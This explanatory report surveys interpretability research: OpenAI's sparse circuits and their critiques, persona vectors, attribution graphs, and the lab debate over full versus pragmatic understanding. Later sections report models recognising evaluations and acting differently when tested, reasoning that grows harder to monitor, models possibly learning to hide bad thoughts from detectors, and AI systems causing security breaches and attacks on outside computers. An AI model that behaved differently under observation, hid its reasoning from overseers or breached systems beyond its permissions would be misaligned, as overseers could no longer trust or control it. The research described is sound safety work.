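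The team trained the sparse model and the bridges to match activations and to keep the predictions of hybrid models close to the dense model's. Each hybrid runs the early layers of one model, converts the activations with a bridge, and runs the remaining layers of the other. Without this second goal, the two models could have similar activations at each layer but use them differently.

In the first steering test, the dense model read a string that began with a double quote. The researchers took the sparse model's channel for quote type and changed the dense model's activations by

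s · (a_single − a_double) · r

Here a_single and a_double are the channel's activations for the two kinds of string, r is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel in the dense model, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

The second test used a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while" or "if", and so should end in a colon. Steering made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker. The team calls these results preliminary. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. The tests show that the bridges can carry some concepts from one model to the other, but not that both models use the same circuits.

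### Costs and limits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights can't use a chip's fastest units, which are built for dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second with those units, but only about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

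The team also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Under Gao's forum post announcing the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. The paper acknowledges that such circuits would be extremely large and that people might need automated tools to understand them. It also suggests training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception.

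Even in the small circuits, some nodes still take part in several concepts, and some carry information in how strongly they activate, especially in harder tasks. A label such as "inside a list" therefore does not fully describe these nodes. The tasks were simple and hand-picked, and the team chose the three circuits it interpreted because they looked simple.

Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs, and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look much better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should usually hurt its performance.

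### Do the circuits match the full model?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that argument. Drori, then in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. The main result mostly held up, as sparse models had smaller circuits on two language tasks and two of the three did on a third.

But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes was enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes for similar accuracy. In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One came to detect questions, although its activation in the full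 model did not distinguish them from statements.

The most worrying test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning data always paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits used the second rule.

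Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, and the bracket predictions suggest that at least one of them is largely right. Drori criticises only the pruning method, not sparse training itself. In an unsigned reply, someone who was apparently one of the OpenAI authors expressed surprise that zeros gave smaller circuits, since "our experiments" had generally found the opposite. The same person did not dispute the evidence that nodes change their behaviour and called it "very crisp".

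Another reply explained how such circuits can arise. Two nodes might both matter to the model, with one adding 3 to the score of the right answer and the other subtracting 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can leave both out of the circuit. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. The adversary would remove only the helpful node, and the circuit would fail the test.

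A circuit can also be incomplete because the model has other ways to produce the same output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in another sparse model. Fourteen reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the right token, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have describable functions, without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, found the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies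 leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They counted a rule as good if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that reliably held up on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. But OpenAI's model was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe than the text Pythia learned from. Drori's models allow a fairer comparison because the sparse and dense versions had the same architecture and training data. The rates were 9.6% for the sparse versions and 1.5% for the dense ones. This is good evidence that sparse training makes models more readable, despite the problems with the pruning. Still, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had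 no short description that held up.

### Cheaper routes to sparse circuits

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI suggested two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models. Researchers could extract sparse circuits from existing dense models or find more efficient training methods.

Yan, Huang and colleagues took the first route in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). They approximate each weight matrix W of an already trained model as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a row of new units between A and B, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate these units one at a time, as they would neurons. The method needs only a small sample of text to identify the inputs W usually receives and make AB most accurate for them.

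Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small in this way, which gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero values further lowered the loss to 3.44. They also used OpenAI's method to train a model with the same number of nonzero weights. It reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. The two methods' circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On two others, ablating the circuits from OpenAI's method had almost no effect or even improved performance, while the new method's circuits still passed the ablation test.

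That is a large saving, but the comparison used models in which about 68% of the weights were zero, far below the 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest. The further training also optimized the replacement to predict text well, not to match the original GPT-2, so its circuits may no longer match the original's.

Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic are working on another way to start from a dense model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies connections that exist only because features share limited space, and that are useless or even harmful. If researchers could reliably identify and remove these connections, a sparse model of the real circuits might remain. So far the work covers a one-layer transformer.

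Cammarata, who doubts that superposition is the main problem, would expect much of this effort to be unnecessary. In the image model InceptionV1, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%, with the same size and training data. The low scores of single weights in dense models do not refute this view, since a neuron with thousands of connections can have a clear meaning even if none of its weights does.

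## Who does this work at OpenAI, and how does it compare with Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

OpenAI had interpretability researchers before it trained SAEs. In 2023 Cammarata, then at the company, started a project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Cammarata recalls that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who co-authored the work, later became head of the interpretability team.

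### The team since Superalignment

OpenAI founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" before joining Anthropic. Sutskever and Leike both co-wrote the SAE paper, which came out in June 2024.

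Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour, the first two names on that paper, stayed at OpenAI and went on to different projects. Dupré la Tour worked on the persona features, and Gao led the work on weight-sparse models. Mossing co-wrote both later papers.

Mossing describes himself as team lead in *Dan Mossing*, his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The profile is undated but was online in December 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a successor. MATS still listed Dupré la Tour as an OpenAI interpretability researcher in June 2026, and Gao was writing publicly about the team's plans in December 2025. Little public information is available about who else remains.

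OpenAI doesn't publish a headcount for its interpretability team. The papers on SAEs, persona features and sparse circuits have nine, eleven and six authors, but these counts are only a rough guide to the team's size, because authors can come from other teams and some members may not have worked on any of the three.

Anthropic has been more open about its numbers. In its April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, it reported that its interpretability team had 17 people and estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, so about a third of the field worked there. Anthropic had hired ten of the 17 during 2023 and expected the team to keep growing substantially into 2025. The team is probably larger now, but there seems to be no newer public figure. The best clue to the size of DeepMind's team is that eight people signed its strategy statement in December 2025. OpenAI's team may well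 be the smallest of the three, or about the size of DeepMind's, but these numbers aren't enough to tell.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. The two teams had set out to do nearly the same thing, and both trained SAEs with millions of latents on the residual stream of a large commercial model. They differed in how they kept the number of active latents small. OpenAI used TopK, while Anthropic kept an L1 penalty but changed it to

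loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁|‖d₁‖ + |z₂|‖d₂‖ + … + |zₙ|‖dₙ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's direction. The lengths close a loophole. A latent with a value of 3 and a direction of length 1 adds exactly as much to the reconstruction as one with a value of 0.3 and a direction of length 10. Under the ordinary penalty, the second version costs only 0.3λ instead of 3λ, so the SAE could dodge the penalty by making its directions longer. With the lengths included, both versions cost 3λ. Anthropic had previously closed the loophole by fixing every length at 1, and it considered the new penalty the most important improvement to its training.

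Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead with this recipe, in SAEs with up to a few million latents, but warned that its initialisation method might cause trouble at larger sizes. Most latents in its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. An OpenAI SAE less than half that size had more live latents.

OpenAI's paper concentrates on scaling laws and measures of quality, while Anthropic's has more about what individual features mean, including features for deception, flattery and insecure code. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This made a better case to the public that features matter, but OpenAI's measurements were more useful for training SAEs.

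### Persona features and persona vectors

In 2025 both companies published work on the directions behind a model's character. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme about six weeks after OpenAI's paper, does not need an SAE. A researcher names a trait, such as "evil", and describes it in a sentence or two. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that could bring it out. The persona vector is

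v = ā₊ − ā₋

where ā₊ is the average activation over answers that show the trait and ā₋ is the average over answers that do not.

This takes much less compute than training an SAE with 2.1 million latents, and anyone can repeat it for a new trait, but the researcher has to know which trait to look for. OpenAI's ranking started from whatever had changed in the model, so nobody had to guess beforehand that quotes from villains or sarcastic advice would be involved. But Chen and Arditi tested their method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI studied GPT-4o, which millions of people were using.

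Researchers can also use persona vectors to check training data before fine-tuning a model on it. They compare the answers in the data with the model's own answers to the same questions, and measure how much further the data's answers lie along the persona vector v. If the average along the "evil" vector is 1.4 for the data and 0.2 for the model's own answers, the difference of 1.2 is a warning that fine-tuning will push the model toward the trait. OpenAI's early-warning result came from models it had already fine-tuned, so this check can be done earlier.

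Chen and Arditi also prevented much of the change by adding the "evil" vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model toward evil answers, the weights don't need to change as much to fit the data. The same reasoning may explain why Drake and Eberstadt made misalignment worse by steering away from a persona during training, since the weights then had to change more.

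### Sparse training and attribution graphs

The companies' approaches to circuits differ more. Anthropic's main work here is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The team trained a transcoder to imitate the model's layers of neurons. For a single prompt, they held the attention weights fixed and added correction terms so that the imitation matched the model's output exactly. Under these conditions, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a connection strength. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

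In one example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using the intermediate step. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

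Anthropic's attribution graphs each explain one answer to one prompt, whereas OpenAI's sparse circuits are meant to explain a behaviour across every input of a certain type. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) says that Anthropic's method gives up some rigor to work on frontier models. That is fair, given the evidence that transcoders can learn unfaithful circuits, though Drori's experiments also raised doubts about the faithfulness of pruned circuits. OpenAI chose rigor over working on frontier models, and has to train a new and very inefficient model first.

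To show the benefit of sparsity, Gao compares OpenAI's sparse circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small that works out which of two people a sentence refers to. That circuit has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all, and leaves out the neurons. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, as Gao partly concedes, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model that nobody had trained to be readable.

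Anthropic had also considered changing the model itself. Its researchers had earlier designed an activation function called SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret, but decided it was the wrong approach. In April 2024 Anthropic set up a small group to work on more interpretable architectures with the people who pretrain its models.

### DeepMind's open tools and its change of course

Of the three labs, DeepMind has done the most to equip outside researchers. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The full set of SAEs that OpenAI released was for GPT-2 small, a model too weak to show most of the behaviour that safety researchers care about. University groups can use Gemma Scope without paying to train SAEs, and they can inspect the language models as well as the SAEs. DeepMind extended Gemma Scope to the newer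 Gemma 3 models in December 2025, even though it had made SAE research a lower priority after its own negative results.

By then the team had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been growing more pessimistic about full reverse engineering since mid-2024, according to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*.

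### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of what works. The model appeared to have no misalignment, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the evaluation. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could go back to measuring how it behaved. Nanda thought years of reverse-engineering work had contributed almost nothing to this.

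His other example is his own team's experience with SAEs. They spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and he doubts they learned much. They made faster progress once they asked what SAEs could do, and concluded that SAEs were mainly useful for discovery.

Nanda therefore wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a later goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but his team tries to stop after two weeks and find a task that would show whether they have learned something true and useful. The summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds a rule called "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes or the model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complicated only if those fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that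 he had become "a big convert to probes".

In an essay published the same month, Gao defends the older goal. Gao first argues that researchers often cannot tell from a model's outward behaviour which explanation of it is correct, for example when the model might be scheming. Gao compares this to fixing software, where a programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future systems will probably be very different from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why the method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

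Gao argues that progress toward "full understanding" can be measured with good tests, such as causal scrubbing and replacing activations with the values that explanations predict. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Gao would start with an interpretable GPT-1 and use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2, but accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

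One reader replied that it is impossible, because a model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Even answering one narrow question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. The reader added that models often compensate when researchers ablate a part, which makes even approximate explanations hard to trust. Another reader supported Gao, arguing that a model trained against a simple detector of bad thoughts may learn to hide them, while deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

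Nanda has the better record so far, since the simple methods have already helped with a commercial model. Gao's case depends on how different future systems will be and how much time is left to study small ones, which experiments on current models can't settle. Their positions are closer in practice than they sound. Nanda still wants room for curiosity, and Gao thanks him for comments on a draft of the essay.

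Gao called the essay a personal opinion, so it shouldn't be read as OpenAI's position. Mossing, by contrast, prefers "simple, practical interpretability approaches" aimed at making models safer, according to his MATS profile, which is close to Nanda's view. OpenAI has published both kinds of work: the persona studies start from a practical problem, while the sparse models are a long-term bet.

Anthropic has since moved toward practical work too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but over the past year has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported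 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers. The priorities Lindsey lists include detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not express and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

These reasons support part of Gao's argument, because they show that an easy safety method, reading what the model writes, is becoming less reliable. But Anthropic is responding by building tools for present models, which is what Nanda recommends. Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most prominent recent project aimed at complete explanations of circuits.

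### OpenAI and Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup backed by Anthropic. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good another way, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

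On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations whose researchers will work inside the company: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to study the internals of OpenAI's models, and will help to monitor training runs and find the causes of problems. Depending on what each assessment needs, the outside researchers can get model checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk to the staff responsible.

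NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Goodfire's role is also less independent than the word "assessment" suggests, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI cannot ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, but welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

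Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In the October essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the outlook for the field. MIT Technology Review reported both replies, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata and Hilton are partly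 talking about different things, since knowing what most neurons respond to doesn't require knowing how the model combines them. Cammarata accepts that the role of such combinations is an open question.
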